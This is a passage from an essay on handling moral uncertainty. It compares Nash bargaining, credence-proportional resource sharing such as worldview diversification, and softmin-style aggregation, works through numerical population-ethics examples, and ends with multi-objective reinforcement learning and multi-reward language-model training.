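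Other researchers use votes to represent disagreement between people. Szabo and Modgil, for example, treat the credence in a theory as the share of a population that supports it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies voting rules to moral views that differ between people and change over time. Each of its demonstration questions has ten synthetic answers, written to match a range of moral outlooks. By design, several of the ten share an outlook, so the voting rules have to handle approximate clones like C and D.

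## Letting the theories bargain or share out resources

Delegates in Bostrom's parliament negotiate before they vote, but his sketch doesn't determine which deal they will strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and replace the negotiation with a formula. The formula comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 worked out what two people should agree on if both could gain from a deal but they prefer different deals.

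### The Nash bargaining solution

The calculation starts from a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. An option's gain on a theory is its value on that theory minus the value of the disagreement point. The formula raises each gain to the power of the credence in the theory and multiplies the results together. With credence *p* in the Total View and the rest in the Average View,

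score = (gain in total)ᵖ × (gain in average)¹⁻ᵖ.

The option with the highest score wins. An option worse than the disagreement point on either view is ruled out because one party would refuse it.

Nash derived the original formula, which has no powers, from four conditions, listed in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025). Rescaling one party's numbers must not change the result. No other option may be better than the winner for one party and at least as good for everyone else. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Removing a losing option must not change the winner. A later version added the powers, which allow the parties to have unequal strength. With the powers, the result is the same whether someone has 50% credence in one theory or 20% and 30% in two identical copies of it.

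Rescaling does not affect the ranking because it changes every option's score by the same factor. Multiplying all the averages by a million also multiplies the gains in average by a million, which at equal credences multiplies every score by 1,000. The same change of units reversed the verdict of MEC. Adding a constant to the averages raises the disagreement point as much as the options, so it cancels out.

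We can apply the formula to A, B and C by using the worst available value on each view as the disagreement point. These values are a total of 200, from A, and an average of 25, from B. A gains nothing in total and B gains nothing in average, so both score zero. C gains 120 in total and 15 in average, so it wins.

If A, B and C are the only options, C wins at every credence short of certainty, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. Someone 99% sure of the Total View would have to choose C. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by allowing lotteries between options. C then wins outright only when the credence in the Total View is between 40% and 60%. At 99%, the solution is a lottery with a 97.5% chance of B and a 2.5% chance of C.

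Their own example has a stronger compromise. One option is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and a third is worth 0.7 on both. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst value, the third option beats every alternative, including every lottery, at any credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

### The weights that a bargain implies

The formula doesn't ask for an exchange rate, but one can be calculated from its result. Maximising the score is the same as maximising its logarithm, which is

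*p* × log(gain in total) + (1 − *p*) × log(gain in average).

If an option's total rises by one small unit, this sum rises by about *p* divided by the gain in total. The same holds for the average. Each theory's weight is therefore its credence divided by its gain, so a theory that has gained little counts for more. At equal credences, the exchange rate between the average and the total is

*k* = gain in total / gain in average.

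For C, this is 120/15, or 8, the same rate that range normalisation produced. Here too, the rate rises in step with the populations, so bargaining avoids the swamping in Eckersley's footnote.

But both gains are measured from the disagreement point, so moving that point changes the rate. The next table uses equal credences and takes a population of one person as the disagreement point. Each entry is the gain in total multiplied by the gain in average.

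| Disagreement point | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person at −50 | 250 × 100 = 25,000 | 450 × 75 = 33,750 | 370 × 90 = 33,300 | B |
| One person at 0 | 200 × 50 = 10,000 | 400 × 25 = 10,000 | 320 × 40 = 12,800 | C |
| One person at 30 | 170 × 20 = 3,400 | Ruled out | 290 × 10 = 2,900 | A |

B wins if the one person's well-being is below about −43, C wins if it is between −43 and about 25, and A wins if it is higher than that but below 50. As with *k* and *m*, each option can win at some setting, even though the theories and credences stay the same.

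When B wins, its gains of 450 and 75 imply a rate of 6, but at that rate the fixed-weight rule would pick C. The two rules disagree because the weights describe small changes, and moving from B to C is a large one. If lotteries are allowed, the solution is a 69% chance of B and a 31% chance of C. The implied rate is then 5.33, at which the fixed-weight rule scores B and C equally.

Putting the disagreement point at zero on both views turns the formula into one of Ng's curves. The total is the average times the number of people, *n*, so the score becomes

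score = average × *n*ᵖ.

At equal credences, the multiplier is the square root of *n*. This curve gives the same ranking at every scale but ranks 10,001 lives at well-being 1 above A. A lower credence in the Total View makes the curve flatter, but any credence above zero still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Choosing the disagreement point

When two people bargain over a house, there is a fact about what happens if they fail to agree: the seller keeps the house. Ethical theories don't really bargain, so nothing in particular would happen if they disagreed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several ways to fill the gap:

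- **The worst value on each theory.** This can cover all the options or only those on the Pareto frontier, which are the options that no alternative beats on one theory without being worse on another.
- **A lottery between the theories' favourites.** Each theory's chance of choosing is equal to its credence.
- **An outcome set independently of the theories' rankings.** Examples are doing nothing and doing whatever is best apart from morality.

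They don't think any of these is uniquely compelling, and would choose whichever point makes the whole theory give satisfactory verdicts. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but someone has to know which verdicts are satisfactory before using the formula to reach them.

In the running case, the lottery leads to C at equal credences, as it did in the parliament. At 70% credence in the Total View, none of the three options is better than the lottery on both views, and only another lottery could be. Doing nothing is harder to apply because, if it means that nobody ever exists, the total is zero but the average is undefined.

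A grant-making example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows why the details matter. Abdullah runs a philanthropic programme and splits his credence between two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
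| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Including the rat experiments can change the choice among the other options, though it seems that it shouldn't, because they are no better than the leaflets on either theory and far worse on one. Without them, the worst values are 10 and 0, and disease eradication wins with gains of 5 and 9. Adding them lowers the worst value on the all-species theory from 10 to −50. At equal credences, cash now scores 60 × 10, or 600, and disease eradication scores 65 × 9, or 585, so cash wins.

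Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that taking the worst values only from the Pareto frontier solves this problem. They add that MEC with structural normalisation has the same problem and can be fixed the same way. The rat experiments also change the winner from disease eradication to cash under range normalisation, unless the range covers only the frontier.

The remedy doesn't help with E, the thousand lives at 1, because E is best on the Total View and so belongs to the frontier. Adding E lowers the worst average from 25 to 1. B then scores 200 × 24, or 4,800, and C scores 120 × 39, or 4,680. B replaces C as the best single option, although E itself scores zero. If lotteries are allowed, the solution is a coin toss between A and E. A disagreement point that doesn't depend on the options would prevent the change from C to B, but if that point is one person at −50, E scores 53,550 and beats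 everything else.

### Small and grand worlds

Bargaining can also give different answers depending on whether someone makes several decisions separately or together. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die. She also has to choose between giving $1 million to homeless people and spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, which slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Her other 50% is in common-sense morality, which strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. The first number in each cell is the value on total utilitarianism, and the second is the value on common-sense morality.

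| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny considers each choice separately, she has two options each time, and the theories disagree about which is better. With the worst values as the disagreement point, the formula gives a fair coin toss for each choice. If she considers the two choices together, the formula selects letting the two die and spending the money on extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. The two coin tosses have an expected value of 0 on both theories, and a one in four chance of producing the combination worth −9 on both.

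Considering everything together is clearly better here but, as with the parliament, nobody could do it for a whole life. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore think a usable method should give roughly the same answer for small decisions as for large ones. They call the formula's failure to do so a problem of small worlds. MEC avoids the problem if its scale is fixed in advance and the theories treat the issues as separate. But Kaczmarek and colleagues note that MEC does have the problem when it normalises the theories afresh for each choice.

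To settle how much to include, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the options should be the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so she should treat them together. The rule gives the right answer in her case and is less arbitrary than choosing a size at will. But it makes the verdict depend on how far ahead a person can plan. Two people with the same credences and the same choices ahead of them could be required to act differently because one can plan a year ahead and the other only a week.

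Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, is less worried, because planning a life is already complicated even for someone with no moral doubts. He imagines a student who has 40% credence that reducing existential risk is the priority and 60% that relieving poverty is, and who must choose a career and decide where to donate. Splitting each by credence would mean spending 40% of a career on AI safety and 60% on international development, which might achieve little in either field. Considering both choices together allows a better deal, in which the student specialises in one field and gives most of the donations to the other cause.

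### Splitting the pot

Many people who are torn between two causes want to give something to each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who has a fixed sum to give and is unsure how to compare poverty relief with animal welfare. If every pound does as much good as the last, MEC tells him to give everything to one cause, unless the two are exactly tied. The Nash formula can recommend a split. Suppose each theory values only its own cause, and the disagreement point is the worst value on each. If James gives a share *s* to poverty relief, the gains are proportional to *s* and 1 − *s*, and the score is

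*s*ᵖ × (1 − *s*)¹⁻ᵖ.

This is highest when *s* equals *p*. James has 60% credence in the theory that favours poverty relief, so he should give poverty relief 60% of the money.

The apparent advantage of that result is doubtful, because a lottery scores just as well on the formula. James could give the whole sum to poverty relief with a 60% chance and to animal welfare with a 40% chance, and the expected gain on each theory would be the same as from splitting the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery. If they wouldn't be, the formula gives the right recommendation for the wrong reason.

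This happens because the formula favours balance between the theories' expected gains but ignores how risky each gain is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare two options with a disagreement point of zero on both theories. In the first, a coin toss decides which theory gets 2 and which gets 1. In the second, the first theory always gets 2 and the second always gets 1. At equal credences, the first option scores 1.5 and the second about 1.41, whereas MEC ranks them equally if the numbers are already on a common scale. An option that could turn out very good or very bad on every theory can therefore score as well as one that is safe on every theory.

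### Stakes without comparisons

Bargaining is attractive partly because it doesn't compare theories, but some of the most persuasive judgements about moral uncertainty seem to require such comparisons. Suppose someone has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Many people think this person should avoid meat because much more is at stake on the second view. If there are only two options and the disagreement point is the worst value on each view, the Nash formula recommends a 60% chance of eating meat, however bad eating meat is on the second view.

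Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this tension. Their partial solution is to compare the stakes of different choices within each theory, which doesn't require a scale shared between theories. Jenny's combined decision works this way, since it follows each theory on the issue that matters more according to that theory. The method only works when someone considers several issues at once, so it depends on how large a world they model.

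The formula also limits fanaticism without ruling it out. Making a theory's stakes a million times larger has no effect, but a badly placed disagreement point can still let an improbable theory determine the choice. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory that values two options at 1 and 0 and the disagreement point at −100, and 1% credence in a theory that values the same options at 0 and 1 and the disagreement point at 0. The formula picks the second option, because disagreement would be so bad on the probable theory that the loss from moving from the first option to the second is very small by comparison.

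In the 2019 paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is worse than at least one version of MEC. Their main reasons were the problem of small worlds and the way the formula handles risk. They thought the best reason to disagree was bargaining's resistance to fanaticism. The version they published in 2024 is more favourable to bargaining and treats the choice between it and MEC with structural normalisation as an open question.

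### Giving each theory a share

Plant starts from everyday bargaining and reaches a more positive conclusion. He imagines dividing a person into sub-agents, each certain of one theory, and giving each a share of the person's money and time equal to the credence in its theory. The sub-agents can spend their shares as they like or trade with one another. Someone with 60% credence in total utilitarianism might therefore spend 60% of their donations on reducing existential risk and 40% on poverty. Plant argues that under MEC, all the money could go to existential risk even if the credence in total utilitarianism were 1%.

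Some choices, such as whether to order meat or a salad, can't be divided up. Plant suggests that in such cases the sub-agents could trade over time. A sub-agent that regards meat as seriously wrong could get the salad in return for supporting more charity work later. Unlike the two-option Nash bargain, such a trade takes into account how much the meal matters on each theory compared with other things.

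Kaczmarek and colleagues turn the idea into a more exact proposal, which they call Moral Marketplace Theory. Their main case is Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and is torn between deworming pills for children abroad and soup kitchens in her town. They find it intuitive that she should divide the money in proportion to her credences, a principle they call Proportionality, and they point out that large donors already do something similar. MEC rarely agrees. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is worth 5 and a dollar for soup kitchens is worth 1, and 40% in a theory with the opposite values. If she gives *d*% of the money to deworming, the expected value is

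0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*.

Every extra dollar for deworming raises this sum, so under MEC she should give deworming everything.

They also argue that moral uncertainty calls for a good compromise between theories, whereas uncertainty about facts calls for a good gamble. Someone who sees moral uncertainty as just another kind of risk will reject that distinction and probably won't share the intuition about Jane.

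Simply dividing the money can be wasteful. In another case, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, which opposes creating people and favours contraception. If she gives half to each, the two programmes cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues give total utilitarianism the value function

10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*,

where *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Anti-natalism has the same function with the signs of the first two terms reversed. The equal split is worth 0 on both theories, while spending everything on nets is worth 3 on both. Taking the split as the disagreement point, the Nash formula recommends spending everything on nets.

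Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original formula without powers, so the credences affect this calculation only through the disagreement point. If the credence in total utilitarianism is 60%, the split is worth 2 on that theory and −2 on anti-natalism. The solution then gives about 12% to fertility and 88% to nets.

For choices that can't be divided, each theory gets lottery tickets instead of money, and the representatives can agree in advance on what the winner will do. In one example, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. One theory counts the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking one shaft saves everyone in it but kills everyone in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. At equal credences, a lottery between the theories' favourite options has an expected value of 15 on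 the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives agree to it.

Sometimes no deal is possible. Someone with 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would then have a 10% chance of having to push him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable, so they offer a second version, which always picks the option the lottery would be most likely to produce.

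In the running case, if the representatives can also agree to lotteries, C wins under the second version whenever credence in the Total View is between 24% and 76%. The range under range-normalised MEC was narrower, from 40% to 60%.

### Whether shares of money imply a rate

Kaczmarek and colleagues claim that their theory needs no comparisons between ethical theories. Two people can trade without comparing how satisfied each of them is. Similarly, multiplying either theory's numbers by ten doesn't change the bargain. Proportional division also avoids the usual kind of swamping, since each theory still controls the same percentage of Jane's fortune if it becomes a thousand times larger.

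The claim is right that the method doesn't require an exchange rate, but the result still implies one. Suppose a donor splits a budget equally between human health and the welfare of hens. At the present level of spending, another $1,000 would buy either one year of healthy human life or 50 better years for hens. If a single person with consistent priorities chose to keep this split, they would be treating 50 better hen-years as equal to one healthy human year. If a new technique doubled what the hen money could buy, the same split would imply a rate of 100 to one, even though neither theory's valuation of hens or humans had changed. A defender can reply that the donor is not a single person with consistent priorities, because the method is meant to represent several moral views at once.

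Anyone using the method must also decide what to divide. Equal shares of money don't give theories equal amounts of value, because some causes cost more to advance than others. Theories can also value time and money differently. One might give most weight to a person's career, and another to their donations. Trade can correct some of these imbalances, but it starts from the shares each theory is given. Those shares therefore play the same role as the disagreement point in the Nash formula, and the theories don't determine them either.

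The claim about fanaticism is strongest when each theory's spending has no effect on the others' goals. Plant imagines a donor with almost no credence in a religion on which saving a soul is incomparably more valuable than saving a life. Under his scheme, the religion gets almost none of the money. But when theories can undo each other's work, a theory with a small share may still have a large effect. Suppose Jane has 99% credence in total utilitarianism and 1% in anti-natalism, and a dollar for contraception now has 99 times as much effect as a dollar for fertility. The two programmes still cancel out, so the disagreement point is still worth 0 on both theories. Under the Nash formula, all the money again goes to malaria nets. That is worth 3 on total utilitarianism, compared with the 10 that would have been possible without anti-natalism.

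Plant raises a different problem about learning. If studying ethics is likely to change a person's credences, it is also likely to change the sub-agents' shares of resources. A sub-agent that expects its share to shrink has a reason to oppose further study, even if the person wants to get closer to the truth.

### Worldview diversification

The best-known example of resource sharing is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, much of it from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes how it divides money between four broad "worldviews", each of which combines moral beliefs with beliefs about facts and strategy. One prioritises measurable improvements in health and well-being, often for the world's poorest people. Another focuses on preventing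 global catastrophes, a third on scientific and technological progress, and a fourth gives weight to animals as well as humans.

The organisation has no precise formula, but it generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, rather than by comparing them on a single scale. It argues that the worldviews may have no common unit, since they disagree about which kinds of things matter as well as how much they matter. It accepts that this position is controversial and that its spending will not be optimal by any one standard. Even with a common scale, money spent on several worldviews can do more good than money spent on one, because the best opportunities within each are limited.

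Coefficient Giving originally defended the approach in 2016 partly by imagining people with different values who had to agree on common principles without knowing who would end up rich. It thought they would probably want anyone with very large resources to support several worldviews. This argument would justify dividing resources among worldviews, but it doesn't determine how much each should get.

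Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects to giving each cause the same budget every year. He calls the units of good in two causes greens and reds. If a funder chooses 10 greens over 2 reds, and 3 reds over 5 greens, its choices imply that a green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds. The next year, opportunities may be better for red and worse for green. If the budgets stay the same, the funder's choices can then imply a range inconsistent with the first.

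This can leave the funder with less of both goods than it could have had. Suppose an extra $1 million buys 10 greens or 5 reds this year, and 5 greens or 10 reds next year. Moving $1 million from red to green this year and the same amount back next year produces 5 more greens and 5 more reds in total. Every worldview could accept the change without anyone needing to know how many reds a green is worth.

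Sempere accepts that trade between worldviews could fix this, but objects that the resulting rates would be "dangling", because they would depend on factors such as negotiating skill and stubbornness. He would prefer funders to estimate directly how much they value different outcomes. In the online discussion of the post, one critic replied that the waste comes from fixing budgets by the year, since a funder with only one worldview would have the same problem, and that letting each worldview save and borrow would solve it. But the critic warned that unrestricted borrowing could defeat the purpose of separate budgets. If concern about AI grew every year, the worldview focused on AI might keep borrowing from the one focused on farm animals and never repay it.

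Sempere also found it inelegant to value a salmon at 0.01% of a human in some situations and 10% in others. Another commenter answered that this happens when budgets are assigned to causes rather than to worldviews. A worldview that includes animals comes with its own exchange rate between salmon and humans, and its budget can be moved to humans if helping salmon becomes too expensive. This makes the rate stable within each worldview. It doesn't settle how to compare a worldview that includes animals with one that doesn't, and the commenter thought that directly estimating a common scale would assume away most of that problem.

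The funder currently combines fixed shares with comparisons. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says it has historically tried to equalise the good done by an extra dollar within cause areas and sometimes across them. Within an area, this may require only an estimate of results. For example, Coefficient Giving planned its 2026 funding for charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator of global health programmes, at a level meant to bring GiveWell's standard for grants roughly in line with its own. Equalising the good done per dollar across areas with different moral aims requires an exchange rate between those aims. The letter also acknowledges that some budget decisions still take money from one worldview to give it to another.

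The amounts can change quickly. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* that its GiveWell commitment for the year would rise from $175 million to $1 billion, as a one-off increase. Unless spending elsewhere or the available opportunities changed to match, the exchange rates implied by the whole portfolio shifted within a year, even though the moral beliefs in each worldview stayed the same.

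## Combining scores with softmin or softmax

The Nash formula gives more weight to a theory that has gained little. Softmin, the last procedure on Eckersley's list, also favours the theory that is doing worst, but it involves no bargaining.

### What the names mean

People use "softmin" and "softmax" for several different calculations. The one that fits Eckersley's argument is a smooth minimum, which turns several scores into one:

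softmin = −(1/*b*) × log[exp(−*b* × *u*₁) + exp(−*b* × *u*₂) + …].

Here *u*₁, *u*₂, … are the values that the theories give to one option, exp(*x*) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*, and *b* is a positive number that sets how closely the result follows the lowest value. Removing both minus signs gives a smooth maximum, which some writers call softmax. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, warn readers about this usage because they use "softmax" for a list of weights. To find each score's weight, they multiply the score by a constant, take the exponential, and divide by the sum of the exponentials for all the scores. The weights are positive and add up to one.

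Eckersley's description of softmin fits the smooth minimum. But the page the paper cites, *softMin* (2014) from Piotr's Computer Vision Matlab Toolbox, documents a function that returns weights. Given 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 at its sharpest setting, the function returns 0, 0, 1 and 0, which identifies the smallest number but doesn't give an option a score.

One could use the weights to average the theories' values into a score. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines a soft maximum in this way for agents with several objectives, along with a matching soft minimum. As a way of combining ethical theories, the weighted average has a serious fault, because an option can score lower than another even when every theory gives it a higher value. If *b* is 0.01 and the totals and averages stay as they are, C scores 56.1. A population of sixteen people at 41 has a higher total and a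 higher average than C, but it scores only 42.3. Its larger total shifts weight onto its average, which is much lower, and this reduces the score by more than the higher total and average raise it.

The formula with the logarithm can't have this problem, because raising any value raises the result. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, prefer it for a different reason. When they used the weighted average to combine the values of a program's possible actions, the estimates never converged in a problem with two states. Their version, "mellowmax", takes the mean of the exponentials instead of the sum. With two theories, this adds (log 2)/*b* to every option's softmin, so the ranking stays the same.

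### Between the average and the minimum

Asadi and Littman prove that their version approaches the ordinary mean as *b* shrinks towards zero, and that it is close to the maximum when *b* is large, or to the minimum if the signs are reversed. Gao and Pavel bound the error of the version with a sum. For softmin with two theories, their bound implies that the result is at most (log 2)/*b* below the lower value. This limit is 0.69 when *b* is 1 and 69 when *b* is 0.01.

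In between, every value has some influence. If one theory's value for an option rises by a small amount, softmin rises by that amount multiplied by

exp(−*b* × *u*ᵢ) / [exp(−*b* × *u*₁) + exp(−*b* × *u*₂) + …].

These multipliers are softmax weights, calculated after multiplying the values by −*b*. For C at *b* = 0.01, the average of 40 has a weight of 94% and the total of 320 has 6%.

Softmin appeals to people who want to respect several theories. In a sum, an enormous value on one theory can make up for a terrible value on another. A strict minimum prevents that, but it ties an option that scores 10 on one theory and 1,000 on another with an option that scores 10 and 11. Softmin ranks the first option higher, while still making it hard for a high value to compensate for a very low one.

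Softmin also handles E, the thousand lives at 1, well. An option's softmin score doesn't depend on which other options are available, so adding E doesn't change the scores of A, B and C. E's average is so low that C can still win when E is available, which it can't under fixed weights.

### Why a larger scale means less influence

Suppose softmin combines each population's total with *k* times its average, and *b* is large enough that the result is practically the lower of the two. The table gives that lower number for each population.

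| *k* | A | B | C | Winner by minimum | Winner by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 40 | A | B |
| 8 | 200 | 200 | 320 | C | C |
| 20 | 200 | 400 | 320 | B | A |

A wins when *k* is below 5, C wins between 5 and 12.8, and B wins above 12.8. This reverses the order under the fixed-weight sum, although the thresholds are similar.

Multiplying the averages by a larger *k* widens the gaps between populations on the Average View. This gives the view more influence in a sum, but in a minimum a view has influence only where its number is the lower one. At *k* = 1, the average is lower for all three populations, so the minimum ranks them by the Average View alone. At *k* = 20, the total is lower for all three, so the minimum ranks them by the Total View alone. Multiplying the averages by 20 to give the Average View more influence would therefore remove its influence on the ranking.

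If populations A, B and C all grow a thousandfold, their totals are at least 200,000, while eight times their averages is at most 400. At *k* = 8, the Average View now determines the choice, and A wins. A population boom like the one in Eckersley's footnote would therefore make the total stop mattering, rather than the average.

Adding a constant to one theory's numbers doesn't change which option has the highest sum, but it can change which option softmin picks. At *k* = 1, adding 280 to every average changes the winner from A to C, and adding 1,000 changes it to B. Engineers use the same exponential form, with probabilities as weights, to measure risk. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) notes that adding a constant to every possible outcome only shifts this measure, whereas multiplying every outcome doesn't simply multiply it. The first property helps when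 all the outcomes are measured in the same unit. But each ethical theory can have a different constant added to its numbers, so softmin needs a shared zero point as well as an exchange rate.

Including credences doesn't fix this. The natural way to include them is to multiply each exponential by the credence in that theory, which is equivalent to adding −(1/*b*) × log(credence) to the theory's numbers. When *b* is large, this adjustment is tiny. At *k* = 1 and *b* = 1, A still wins unless credence in the Average View is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰. Under softmin, an improbable theory can determine the result if its scores are low enough, just as it can under MEC if its stakes are enormous.

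### A second rate inside *b*

Even with *k* fixed at 1, the choice of *b* can make any of the three populations win. The scores below use the mean of the exponentials, so they are easy to compare with ordinary averages.

| *b* | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 122.2 | 195.0 | 170.2 | B |
| 0.01 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 103.4 | C |
| 1 | 50.7 | 25.7 | 40.7 | A |

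B wins when *b* is below about 0.005, C wins between 0.005 and 0.012, and A wins above that. At the low end the rule is nearly the fixed-weight sum with *k* = 1, which picks B, and at the high end it is nearly the minimum, which picks A.

Dividing the weight on the average by the weight on the total gives the number of units of total well-being that count as much as one unit of average well-being:

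local rate = *k* × exp[*b* × (total − *k* × average)].

At *k* = 1 and *b* = 0.01, the rate is about 4.5 for A, 16 for C and 43 for B. So softmin does contain exchange rates, but it uses a different one for each option. A result that Gao and Pavel give for the smooth maximum, with the signs reversed, shows this in another way. Softmin is the lowest total that an opponent could reach by choosing the weights separately for each option, where the total is the weighted sum plus a penalty for uneven weights. A larger *b* makes the penalty smaller. With no penalty, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest value.

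The theories don't determine *b*, and a value that works in one set of units fails in another. *Basic properties of the soft maximum* (Cook, 2011) illustrates this with the constant set to 1. The soft maximum of 1 and 2 is then 2.31, well above the true maximum, but the soft maximum of 10 and 20 is 20.00004. Multiplying all the scores by ten hardens the function exactly as multiplying *b* by ten would. In the table, 0.01 is a middling value of *b* only because the totals are in the hundreds.

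### Softmax as a random choice

Softmax weights can also serve as probabilities. A person or program then draws an option at random, with better chances for higher-scoring options, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. Gao and Pavel show that this is equivalent to adding a certain kind of random noise to every score and then picking the option with the highest total.

The options need combined scores before the draw, so an exchange rate has already been applied. With fixed weights at *k* = 8, A and B score 600 and C scores 640. If the constant in the softmax is 0.01, C has a 43% chance and the others have 29% each. Multiplying all three scores by ten leaves their ranking unchanged but raises C's chance to 96%. Rescaling therefore changes how random the choice is, while adding the same number to every score has no effect.

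Random choice makes sense for a program that is still learning, since it learns nothing from actions it never tries. Asadi and Littman describe this as avoiding "starving" the other actions. Random choice is harder to justify for someone who already knows the options and will choose once. At the original scale, adding D, which is worse than C on both views, gives D a 27% chance of being chosen and cuts C's chance to 31%.

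### Soft maximin in reinforcement learning

In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) tested functions like softmin in reinforcement learning. "Maximin" means choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. They wanted each objective to stand for a moral system or value, and assumed nobody could determine a precise conversion rate between values.

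Smith and colleagues started from an earlier function called MORE, which adds up −exp(−*x*) over all the objectives, where *x* is the score on an objective. MORE ranks options exactly as softmin does when *b* is 1. Its drawback is that gains above zero soon count for almost nothing. Their main proposal, SFELLA, keeps the exponential for negative scores, as 1 − exp(−*x*), but uses log(*x* + 1) for positive ones, so large gains still matter somewhat.

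They compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with a threshold rule, under which the program first brings a safety objective up to a set level and then pursues the main goal. In four small grid worlds, the program received one reward for finishing its task and another for avoiding side effects. It delivered bottles that might break if dropped, delivered bottles it could pick up again, passed through doors it should close, or pushed a box that could get stuck in a corner. A score hidden from the program measured how well it had really done. The table shows the average hidden score during 5,000 rounds of training, over 100 repetitions.

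| Task | SFELLA | Threshold rule | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.0 | 27.1 | 28.8 |
| Doors | 4.4 | 3.9 | −0.5 |
| Pushing a box | −10.3 | 10.8 | −15.0 |

SFELLA did better than the threshold rule on three tasks and far worse on the fourth. After training, the two scored almost the same on those three, but on the fourth, the box task, SFELLA scored 4.4 and the threshold rule scored 40. The threshold rule had the advantage of settings tuned to these tasks. On the breakable bottles task, the threshold rule's learning sometimes stalled because it ignored the main goal until it had met the safety threshold.

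Smith and colleagues then multiplied one reward at a time by factors from 0.01 to 100. They had expected SFELLA to handle these changes better than the threshold rule, but the results were mixed. Making the main reward 100 times larger did not lower its final score in the tasks with breakable bottles or doors. Making the safety reward 100 times smaller cut its final score from 36 to 7 with the bottles and from 43 to 25 with the doors. Making the safety reward ten times larger raised its score on the box task from 4.4 to 40, so the earlier failure was largely due to the choice of units.

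Much of this pattern comes from the shape of the function. Multiplying a large positive number by 100 adds only about 4.6 to its logarithm, whereas the exponential used for negative numbers is very sensitive to scale. The running case has only positive numbers, and SFELLA picks C whether *k* is 1, 8 or 20. Adding logarithms is like multiplying the scores, so the rule is almost the same as the Nash formula with equal credences and a disagreement point of zero. SFELLA is insensitive to *k* here because it relies on a zero point instead.

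A final experiment compared SFELLA with MORE in a world where a program had to keep up its supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. When a visit to the gold was worth 16 times as much as at first, SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps there and MORE spent 40. MORE's visits peaked at a fairly low value of gold and then fell as gold became more valuable, because a few visits raised the gold score enough for the program to turn to whichever score was lowest. The same effect made a larger *k* weaken the Average View.

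Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3, but the rewards in these tasks varied much more widely. They suggested multiplying each objective by its own constant before applying the function, but left that for later work. Those constants would be exchange rates, which the project was meant to avoid.

### Several rewards for one language model

Developers now face the same problem when they train language models for accuracy, format, length and safety at once. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. When each answer gets several rewards, developers have usually added them up and then normalised the sum within each group of answers.

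*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual practice of adding rewards before normalising them can lose information. Suppose there are two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, and one answer earns nothing. The training signal is the same whether the other answer earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Their method normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which makes the signal twice as strong when the answer earns both rewards as when it earns one. It beat the usual practice in tests on tool use, mathematics and coding.

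Differences in scale also cause trouble. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a vote among the model's own answers, which runs from 0 to 1, with the model's certainty, whose scale depends on the size of its vocabulary. Adding the two before normalising them gave certainty roughly ten times as much influence on training and left the vote with practically none.

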